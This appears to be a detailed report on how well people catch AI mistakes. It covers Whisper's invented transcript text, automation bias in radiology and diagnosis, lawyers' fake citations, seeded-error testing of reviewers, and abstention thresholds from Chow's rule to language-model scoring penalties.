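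Checking costs much less when likely errors are flagged for reviewers. Chohlas-Wood assumed that each flag takes 5 minutes to review, that 80% of flags are real and that staff time costs $40 an hour. On those assumptions, each corrected error costs about $5, excluding the software and the work of making the correction. SNAP's official error rate for 2024 counted only errors of more than $56, so these checks would be well worth their cost if the assumptions held.

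### A matrix for comparing products

Saxena and colleagues offer a rougher method that needs no numbers. They place a product on a three-by-three matrix according to how easy its errors are to detect and how much effort it takes to mitigate them. Spelling mistakes in a word processor are easy to detect, while miscounted steps on a fitness tracker are hard to detect. Ignoring a bad Netflix recommendation takes almost no effort, while retraining a bank's fraud detection model takes a lot. The risk is highest when errors are hard to detect and take a lot of effort to mitigate, and the researchers put legal motions drafted by ChatGPT in this category.

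This is one of seven matrices they developed from 774 cases. They started with 478 cases of harm from two databases of AI incidents and from academic surveys. After leaving out deliberate misuse, such as deepfake pornography, and merging similar incidents, they had 261. They then added 64 widely used applications and 449 industry case studies. Five researchers labelled the possible causes of failure and grouped them in weekly discussions over 12 months, with feedback from about 20 academics, five data scientists and three designers.

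The matrix is useful for starting an argument within a team, but the positions on it are judgments. The cases can't show how often hard-to-detect errors lead to harm. An incident database contains only mistakes that somebody eventually noticed, so it probably underrepresents these errors.

A team has to consider severity alongside the matrix. A step tracker's miscount is hard to detect but does no harm, because the owner mostly cares about trends. Saxena and colleagues recommend a comprehensive plan for limiting the damage when errors are severe and hard to detect, as in automated stock trading. They accept that mild, obvious errors may need no mitigation. Their framework includes no axis for whether the person who could detect an error is the person it would harm.

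### Blind people using object recognition

Phone apps that identify objects are most useful to people who cannot see whether the answer is right. Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, gave 12 blind and low-vision people an app that recognised 15 grocery products. At home, participants photographed each product, listened to the app read out a label, and judged whether the label was correct. If the app's confidence was low, it said "Don't know" and they took another photo. They went through all the products twice.

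The app was right 76% of the time, and participants noticed on average 49% of its errors. By the formula above, even if they could have corrected every error they noticed, about 12% of the labels would have stayed wrong. Participants decided faster the second time but were not significantly better at spotting errors. Many of the products were hard to tell apart by touch. Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, for example, come in packaging of the same shape and weight.

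Everyday catch rates could be higher or lower than this. Participants knew which 15 products they had and were looking for errors, which should have helped them, but people at home usually know roughly what they bought. The interviews suggest that many people don't check at all. Participants described 20 cases of regularly using a particular app, and in nine they never verified its output. One said of banknotes, "if it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it". In six cases they reported never encountering an error, but they may simply not have noticed one.

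Participants cared about errors, especially in bills, banknotes and expiry dates, but they lacked an independent way to check the app's answers. Taking another photo with the same app is a weak check because the app may repeat its mistake. A different app is better, and a sighted person is better still, but most participants preferred to manage without sighted help. For expiry dates and medicine doses, developers should probably offer a quick way to reach a sighted person rather than rely on users to suspect a mistake.

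### Readers of machine translation

People who don't know the source language can notice clumsy wording in a translation, but clumsy wording rarely causes the harm. If a landlord writes that a tenant doesn't have to move out by Friday and the translation leaves out the negation, the sentence still reads naturally, so the tenant doesn't notice the mistake and prepares to move.

Saxena and colleagues cite translation as a product whose frequent errors can be acceptable because they are mild. That is reasonable for a restaurant menu, where the diner will soon see what arrives, but not for a tenancy letter or a medicine leaflet. They also expect translation to be worse for less commonly used languages, because developers have fewer translated texts to train on, so a team that tests only the major languages will overestimate how well the product works in others.

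Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper sometimes produced text in another language even though they had set the language to English. One Ukrainian passage was faithful to what the speaker had said, but Whisper made up a Chinese passage that ended with "thanks for watching". Someone who reads neither language could not tell which passage to trust. The researchers left such passages out of their count because checking them would have required more resources.

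A reader who doesn't know the source language can still check parts of a translation. Digits often look the same in both languages, so the reader can compare doses, prices and dates with the original. The reader can also try a second translation system. A disagreement between the two is a warning, although both may make the same mistake. Translating the text back into the source language doesn't help this reader, but it may help the writer. A doctor who sends translated instructions to a patient knows what they were supposed to mean, so it makes sense for the doctor to do this check. Even then, translating back can reverse an error and hide it.

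### Clinicians whose recordings are gone

Doctors increasingly use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. They seem well placed to filter out its mistakes, because they were in the room and have a duty to the patient, but this is harder when the software invents text and the recording no longer exists.

Koenecke and colleagues ran 13,140 short clips through Whisper in April and May 2023, using recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury, and a control group. Whisper's invented text usually changed from one run to the next, so the researchers ran the clips twice, compared the results with each other and with human transcripts, and reviewed the suspicious ones by hand. They found invented text for 187 clips, or 1.4% (1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others). They judged 38% of the affected transcripts harmful, for example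 because Whisper had added violence, a false name or an illness. The true rate of invented text is probably higher than 1.4%, because their method missed any invention that was the same both times.

A doctor signs the whole note, so the error rate per note matters more than the 1.4% rate per clip. The clips averaged about ten seconds. If a ten-minute consultation were equivalent to 60 independent clips, the chance of at least one containing invented text would be 57%. This is only an illustration, since inventions probably cluster in recordings with long pauses. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, recommend reporting a separate rate for invented text, which barely changes the word error rate of a long transcript.

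Whisper has improved since then. When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 clips again in December 2023, it produced invented text for only 12 of them. Services from five other companies produced none, but the comparison favours them because the clips were chosen for Whisper's earlier failures.

Whisper still sometimes produces text for recordings that contain no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that the large-v3 version did this for 40.3% of such recordings. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues used a different test set and cut the same version's rate from 87% to 27% by adjusting its internal activity.

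According to *Calm-Whisper* (2025), reviewers can recognise and filter out most of the text that Whisper invents during speech. This is plausible for obvious errors, such as "Thank you for watching!" in a patient's notes or "hyperactivated antibiotics", a nonexistent drug that Whisper put in one transcript. An invented mention of an ordinary drug at an ordinary dose would be much harder to spot.

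Burke and Schellmann reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians had started using Nabla's Whisper-based tool, which erases the audio. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told them, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Nabla confirms on its website that it doesn't retain recordings. It keeps transcripts and notes for 14 days by default so that doctors can review them.

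The transcript helps a doctor find mistakes that the software made when it turned the transcript into a note. It doesn't help with words that the software misheard or invented while transcribing, because those are in the transcript too. The doctor can only check those from memory, which may be good enough a minute after the patient leaves but is much less reliable after a full day of appointments.

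Nabla responded in *How Nabla uses Whisper* (2024) that it had trained its own model on 7,000 hours of annotated medical consultations. It reported in *Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine* (2024) that this model did not have the problem on the 187 clips from the Whisper study. Even if true, this is weak evidence, because an OpenAI update had already fixed 175 of them.

Patients can provide a second check because they know which drugs they take and were present at the consultation. UChicago Medicine's *AI in the exam room* encourages them to read their notes and message their clinician about any errors, but many patients won't read the notes.

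If Nabla kept the recording until the doctor approved the note, and then erased it, the doctor could replay a doubtful passage. Deleting the audio sooner does protect patients' privacy, and some people object strongly to companies having it. But Nabla already keeps the transcript, which is also sensitive, for two weeks, so keeping the audio until the note is approved would add a fairly small risk.

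### When an explanation helps

Developers often add an explanation to an AI's answer, hoping it will help users judge whether to accept the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. The paper's standard is "complementary performance", meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

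Their main example is a maze. An AI says there is a way through. Without an explanation, the user has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the user can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall, which is faster than finding a path. This check can confirm that there is a way through but can't rule one out, because the maze may have another path even if the drawn one crosses a wall.

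Most explanations instead show which features influenced the AI. Suppose an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects. The reviewer may go on to call the film terrible, so the highlighted words aren't enough to check the classification. Highlighting does work for a factual question, such as where Albert Einstein was born, because the highlighted sentence contains the answer, provided the source is trustworthy. Fok and Weld conclude that if users can check an answer with an explanation, it matters little whether the explanation accurately describes how the AI reached that answer.

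Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21, people with explanations did not achieve complementary performance, and none of those explanations allowed verification. In all five clear successes, the explanations did allow verification. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, so knowing which ones had worked could have influenced them.

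The remaining three results complicate the argument, because the teams did better than either the person or the AI alone even though the explanations did not allow verification. The teams also did better than either alone when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, which fits the claim that the explanations added nothing. It also means that people can sometimes filter mistakes without verifying anything, by knowing when to be suspicious.

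If checking answers takes little effort, even a very inaccurate system can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time. The person can always recognise the AI's correct answers, so they accept those and classify the rest alone, for an accuracy of 10% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%. This calculation leaves out the time spent rejecting nine out of ten answers, and that time would probably make the system not worth using.

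By this standard, a citation is a good explanation if the user can open the source and find the claim in it. A lawyer can usually check quickly whether a cited case exists, so a made-up case is easier to catch than Saxena and colleagues suggest. Deciding whether a real case supports the argument takes longer. And the lawyer can't tell from a list of citations whether the AI left out a case, even one that would lose the client the trial.

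Highlighting uncertain words in a transcript shows the reader where to look but not what the speaker said. If the recording still exists, the reader can quickly check by playing those few seconds. If it doesn't, the doctor has to rely on memory or ask the patient again. Highlights can also miss mistakes the software makes with high confidence. A developer could instead mark every passage that changes when the software transcribes the same audio twice, which is how Koenecke and colleagues found most of their suspected errors. But an invented sentence that came out the same both times would still go unmarked.

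## Measuring how many mistakes people catch in practice

People who can check an output often don't, or they check it and still miss the mistake. Catch rates in published experiments are well below the 90% or 99% that a product team might assume, so a team that relies on filtering has to measure how many mistakes its own users catch.

### Why people miss mistakes they could catch

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can come from reasonable trust as well as laziness. Someone who has seen a system get 50 answers right in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be right, but they will probably accept a wrong answer with just as little checking.

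Attention also fades during monotonous work. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Someone who reviews hundreds of mostly correct outputs has a similar job, and often has a quota to meet.

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in images of cluttered luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

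If reviewers of AI outputs behave the same way, the catch rate will fall as the system improves. Suppose a system gets 10% of its outputs wrong and users catch 80% of the mistakes, so 2% of outputs stay wrong. An upgrade cuts the error rate to 3%, but users become less careful and catch only 30% of the mistakes, so 2.1% of outputs stay wrong, slightly more than before.

The luggage experiment suggests that the catch rate doesn't usually fall that steeply. Tools became 50 times rarer, while the share that people missed rose about fourfold. The share of images with a missed tool therefore fell from 3.5% to 0.3%. If people had still missed only 7% of the tools, it would have fallen to 0.07%. On this evidence, a better system probably still leaves fewer mistakes uncorrected, but their number falls proportionally less than the system's error rate.

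### Experts and planted errors

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured how well experts catch mistakes made by an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos themselves. They then saw the system's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers told them to verify because the system could be wrong, but didn't tell them that they had planted errors by changing some of its scores by at least two points.

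The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the 80 correct outputs. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, the largest the scale allows. They caught undeserved praise more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

Some conditions made errors easier to catch than they would be at work. The experts had already formed their own opinion of each video, and the researchers left out planted errors that nobody could have verified from the video alone. But teaching quality is partly a matter of judgment, and the experts often disagreed, so people might catch more errors in something like an invoice.

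When reviewers wrongly dispute 10% of correct outputs, they can add more mistakes than they remove. If a system gets 100 of 1,000 outputs wrong, reviewers with these rates would catch 44 mistakes and dispute 90 correct outputs, so about two out of three objections would be wrong. If every valid objection fixed a mistake and every wrong one created a mistake, the total would rise from 100 to 146. Under these assumptions, review reduces mistakes only if more than about 19% of outputs are wrong. This is a worst case, because a second look would settle many objections. Some of the "correct" scores in the study were also a point away from the reference score, so some objections to them were reasonable.

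### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

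| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the difference arises because the right suggestions helped radiologists. Even so, the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

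Experience gave readers more protection against the AI's mistakes in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the difference is suggestive at best.

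The AI can also mislead readers by missing a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which the median reader found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had wrongly marked the case as cancer-free. Readers also spent less time looking at those cases. This fits the previous section's point that omissions are harder to catch than false statements.

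Training doesn't solve the problem either. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the 44 physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

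*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average diagnostic score of 73.3% for this group and 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the three flawed ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot. The trial had no group without AI and no group without training, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none, or how much the course helped.

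### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, University of Pennsylvania researchers Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people with and without AI seven problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

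In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. For each problem, the chatbot randomly gave either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they rejected its answer only 20.2% of the time. They were also more confident in their answers than people who worked alone (77% against 65%), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

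That 20.2% catch rate is probably lower than the rate for most ordinary mistakes, because the chatbot gave the same wrong answer that people's intuition suggested. More than half of the answers from people working alone were also wrong. Participants also had little reason to care whether they were right.

A second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem. They were no more likely than the others to follow wrong advice (72.3% against 74.6%), but when they rejected it, they were clearly worse at finding the right answer. Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer rejected it and solved the problem 19.7% of the time, compared with only 6.2% under time pressure. A combined analysis, however, found that people followed wrong advice more often under time pressure, so the evidence on whether time pressure makes people more trusting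 is mixed.

### How reliable an aid has to be

A common rule of thumb from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, is that people do worse with an automatic diagnostic aid than without one if it is right less than about 70% of the time. Wickens and Dixon estimated this threshold in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007) by combining 35 results from 20 studies of people using such aids. They also found that reliability mattered more when people had a heavy workload, presumably because busy people depend more on the aid.

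The 70% threshold varies by task, though. By a rough calculation from Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people would have benefited from a chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time, assuming its accuracy didn't affect how much they relied on it. This break-even point is low because people did badly on these problems without help. For a task that people already do well, even 70% could be far too low. An aid above the break-even point helps on average, but its remaining mistakes may still be unacceptable.

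*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, a person and an AI together did better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong times. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains.

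Reviewers who are less accurate than a system may lower its accuracy, which is a problem for a team that wants to use them to make an already accurate system safer. They could still be worth having if they catch the most harmful mistakes, but average accuracy won't show whether they do.

### Invented cases in court filings

Many lawyers file briefs citing cases that a chatbot invented, even though they can look up a case in a minute or two and risk heavy penalties for citing one that doesn't exist. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists court cases involving material that generative AI made up, mostly false citations. It contained 1,545 cases on 4 June 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

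The database can't give a catch rate because nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers removed before filing or how many the courts never noticed. It also includes filings by people who represent themselves and may not know how to look up a case.

National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which a lawyer filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. By his own account, he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When the court ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and so did the brief he filed after that. In February 2026, Judge Failla entered a default judgment against his client. In October, she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

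Checking all 60 citations in the brief would have taken two hours at two minutes each. Even if a chatbot invented only one citation in a hundred, a brief with that many would have about a 45% chance of containing at least one fake.

Using AI to check AI is common outside legal work too. In a GWI survey of British business leaders, reported in ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, only 29% said they verify AI outputs "most of the time", and 36% said they cross-check with a different AI tool. The exact percentages may be off, because the answers are self-reported and GWI, a research company, sells consumer data as an alternative.

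Some lawyers evidently don't read what they file. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes another New York case, in which a filing still contained the chatbot's sentence beginning "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text", a mistake that a reader could spot without legal training.

Sometimes the person who signs a document has no real chance to check it. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports a Delaware ruling that three lawyers broke professional conduct rules over a brief that cited invented authorities. The judge fined only two of them. The third, local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute, but he took responsibility for it.

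### Green's case against requiring human oversight

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or recommend such oversight. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong and overriding it only then.

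Green's more important argument is that when lawmakers assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, a government agency can adopt a flawed or unjust algorithm and defend it by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. Requiring human oversight makes the algorithm look safe without improving it, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official instead of on the people who chose and built the algorithm. Green proposes that an agency should first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject the plan.

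The experiments above support much of this. An approval process that counts "a doctor reviews every case" as a safeguard, without measuring how many mistakes doctors catch, may be relying on a review that catches very few. The Delaware case also shows that a person can be formally responsible for a check they had little time to make.

But people can sometimes catch an AI's mistakes. The very experienced readers in the aneurysm study resisted the AI's false findings, and the catch rate in Shaw and Nave's experiments depended heavily on the conditions. If better working conditions can raise the catch rate far enough, oversight may be worth requiring. A team would still need the evidence Green demands, because it can't know whether its conditions are good enough until it measures the catch rate.

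### What raises the catch rate, and what it costs

Shaw and Nave's third experiment produced one of the larger improvements. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. However, they still followed most of the wrong advice. Because they received the money and feedback together, the effect of each is unknown. Most workplaces can't give such immediate feedback on real cases because they rely on the reviewer to determine whether each output is right.

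Deciding before seeing the output seems to protect people from wrong advice. The EduPanel experts scored each video first. They disagreed with fewer than half of the planted errors, but they revised only 21% of their scores when they saw one. By the published percentages, they moved toward the planted error in about 4% of all cases.

They were also reluctant to accept good advice, revising only 17% of their scores when the system was right. In *Who Goes First?*, a direct comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) similarly found that those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Recording an answer first didn't lengthen the task in their study, but it would for work such as drafting letters, where people who write their own version first save no time.

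A forced check makes the user do something before accepting an answer, such as waiting or making a first attempt. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs in an experiment with 199 people and found that they reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's answer did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company under pressure to please its users may remove the check that works best. People who enjoy effortful thinking may need these checks least, but they benefited more from them than others did.

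Highlighting doubtful answers also shows some promise. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians trained to use AI diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

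The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so either one might account for most of the benefit. A wrong green light might also make reviewers check less carefully, just as the mammography readers looked less carefully at cancers the AI had missed. A team that adds such a signal should therefore measure the catch rate separately for mistakes the signal fails to flag.

Other remedies have less evidence behind them. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggests that users should feel accountable for their decisions. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) suggests training people to notice when they are surrendering their judgment to AI. Both suggestions are sensible, but the lawyers missed mistakes despite being fully accountable, as did the physicians in Pakistan despite their training.

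### How to run a seeded-error test

A seeded-error test measures the catch rate by planting known mistakes among real outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and then notifies the operator that the images were inserted.

1. Define a catch. It should be the action that prevents harm, such as correcting a letter before it goes out. A reviewer who feels doubtful but approves the letter hasn't caught anything. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of doctors in training, scored their reading of each breast image separately from the treatment decision, because someone can get one right and the other wrong.
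2. Choose the kinds of mistakes. The best source is real mistakes that specialists found by checking a random sample of outputs thoroughly. The set should include omissions and plausible errors as well as obvious ones. A second specialist should confirm that each planted error is wrong and that a reviewer could discover this with the information available at work.
3. Decide how many to plant. About 100 of each important kind is a reasonable start, spread over many reviewers so that one careless or brilliant person doesn't determine the result.
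4. Keep them rare. The experiments above made about a quarter to a half of the outputs wrong, which probably makes people more alert than they would be at work. If a system's real error rate is 3%, one planted error per 100 outputs raises the total only to about 4%. Planting 200 errors at that rate takes 20,000 outputs, or 20 working days for 20 people who each review 50 a day. A product with too few outputs will need a higher share, and the team should treat the resulting catch rate as optimistic.
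5. Keep the workload normal. Reviewers should have their usual deadlines, screens and interruptions. They should know that the company runs such tests, but not when. If this knowledge makes them more careful, the company should keep testing permanently, or the result will describe a level of care that ends with the test.
6. Stop the planted errors from doing harm. Software should hold back every planted error that a reviewer approves. If the team can't guarantee this, as may be the case with prescriptions, it should use copies of old cases.
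7. Record false alarms and time. The team needs to know how many correct outputs reviewers changed for the worse and how long each check took.

Planting more errors makes the result more precise. The table shows the 95% confidence interval, a standard range of plausible values, assuming reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors and the raw error rate is 3%.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | Plausible catch rate | Outputs that stay wrong |
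|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 20 | 61–91% | 0.3–1.2% |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% | 0.4–0.9% |
| 400 | 320 | 76–84% | 0.5–0.7% |

The test with 25 planted errors can't show whether the product meets a 1% limit. The ranges assume that reviewers correct every error they catch and that each catch is independent of the others. They would be wider if some reviewers were much better at catching errors than others.

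The team should calculate the catch rate for each kind of mistake and weight it by how common that kind is in real use. Suppose reviewers catch 90 of 100 planted wrong figures and 50 of 100 planted omissions, or 70% overall. If two-thirds of the system's real mistakes are omissions, the weighted catch rate is about 63%, and an error rate of 3% before review falls to 1.1%. But if reviewers also introduce mistakes into 1% of the correct outputs, the final error rate is about 2.1%. Checking every output then reduces the error rate by less than a third, which may not justify the cost.

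A low catch rate is usually a reason to change the task, the tools or the time allowed. If managers punish individual reviewers for missed errors, they can protect themselves by disputing everything, which will increase false alarms.

The team should repeat the test after every major upgrade, because reviewers may become less careful as mistakes become rarer. If an upgrade halves the raw error rate but reviewers miss at least twice the share of mistakes they missed before, the number that get through won't fall.

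## Making the system hold back uncertain cases

Reviewers who check every output miss many mistakes, partly because most of what they see is correct. If the system's confidence scores show which outputs are doubtful, software can send only those to a person and let the rest through. Engineers call this abstention, or the reject option. The system's coverage is the share of cases it handles itself.

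### Chow's rule

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out where to put the threshold in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Let p be the probability that the system's best answer is right, C the cost of a wrong answer, and d the cost of referring a case to a person. Answering costs (1 − p)C on average, so the system should answer only when that is less than d, which means when

$$p > 1 - \frac{d}{C}.$$

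If a bank pays 20 cents to have a clerk read a cheque and $10 to sort out a wrong amount, the system should read only the cheques it is more than 98% likely to get right and refer the rest to a clerk. If clerks misread 1% of the cheques they receive, each referral costs 30 cents on average, and the threshold drops to 97%.

A higher threshold reduces both errors and coverage. The table shows the trade-off for a hypothetical system that reads 1,000 forms and would get 70 wrong if it answered every time.

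| Threshold | Forms handled (coverage) | Forms referred | Errors in handled forms | Error rate in handled forms |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| none | 1,000 (100%) | 0 | 70 | 7.0% |
| 50% | 960 (96%) | 40 | 40 | 4.2% |
| 80% | 900 (90%) | 100 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 95% | 800 (80%) | 200 | 8 | 1.0% |
| 99% | 600 (60%) | 400 | 2 | 0.3% |

If staff handle every referred form correctly, the first 40 referrals prevent 30 errors. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% adds 200 referrals and prevents only six more errors, so it is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about 33 times as much as a referral. A team that has a limit on errors, but no estimate of what an error costs, can use the errors column to choose a threshold. If it will accept eight errors in 1,000 forms, it can set the threshold at 95% and will need enough staff for 200 referrals.

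### Reading cheques and postcodes

Banks were using abstention in the 1990s. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, describe a system for reading the amount on a cheque. To be economically viable, the bank's system had to read half of the cheques with less than 1% error, while clerks read the other half. The researchers wrote this as 50% correct, 49% rejected and 1% wrong.

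The system looked for the amount on the cheque, cut it into possible characters in several ways, and scored every combination that formed a valid amount. Its confidence depended on how much better the best reading scored than the others, not on the best score alone, because scores from different cheques aren't comparable. A faint "$100" may have no plausible alternative, while a dark scrawl on another cheque could be $100 or $700.

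On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the system read 82% correctly, rejected 17% and got 1% wrong. The previous system had read 68% correctly, rejected 31% and also got 1% wrong. The new system therefore cut the number of cheques left to clerks by almost half, with about the same error rate. Several American banks began using it in June 1996, and LeCun and colleagues report that it read millions of cheques a day, though their introduction gives the figure as millions a month.

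The 1% error rate is based on about six misread cheques in the test, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 2%. It is also a share of all cheques, including the rejected ones. The system misread about 1.2% of the cheques it did not reject, and the bank's minimum condition would have allowed 2%. The gap between these two ways of measuring error grows as the system rejects more cases. A system that answers one case in ten and gets a tenth of those wrong also has an error rate of 1% as a share of all cases.

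Even a true error rate of 1% means 10,000 wrong amounts in every million cheques. A bank may tolerate that because customers can compare their statements with the cheques they wrote, and the bank can correct the mistakes.

*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes an earlier system that read handwritten US postcodes one digit at a time. Its error rate was 3.4% on a mixture of handwritten and printed digits. To get down to 1%, the system had to reject 5.7% of the digits, or 9% when tested on handwritten ones alone. Le Cun and colleagues pointed out that users care less about the raw error rate than about how many rejections it takes to reach the accuracy they need.

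Those rejection rates are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same digits on which they reported results. The rates also apply to single digits, while a post office has to read whole postcodes. If the system rejected 9% of digits independently, 38% of five-digit postcodes would contain at least one rejected digit. The real share was probably lower, since untidy writing tends to affect several digits in the same postcode, but still well above 9%.

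### Why language models guess

A language model can abstain by answering "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests discourage this because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore only help a model's score. For example, a model that guesses a random date for someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

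The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of four older tests of general knowledge, common sense, programming and school mathematics.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers. If a model should answer only when it is more than t likely to be right, it should lose t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point when t is 50%, 3 points when t is 75%, and 9 points when t is 90%. The same formula gives λ, the relative weight of a false positive, for a flagging threshold of t. Answering only above t is Chow's rule with 1 − t in place of d/C.

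OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the company's older o4-mini with its newer GPT-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The results show how much the penalty matters. The last three rows apply the proposed scoring to the published percentages.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
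| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points at a 50% target (penalty 1) | −4 | −51 |
| Points at a 75% target (penalty 3) | −56 | −201 |

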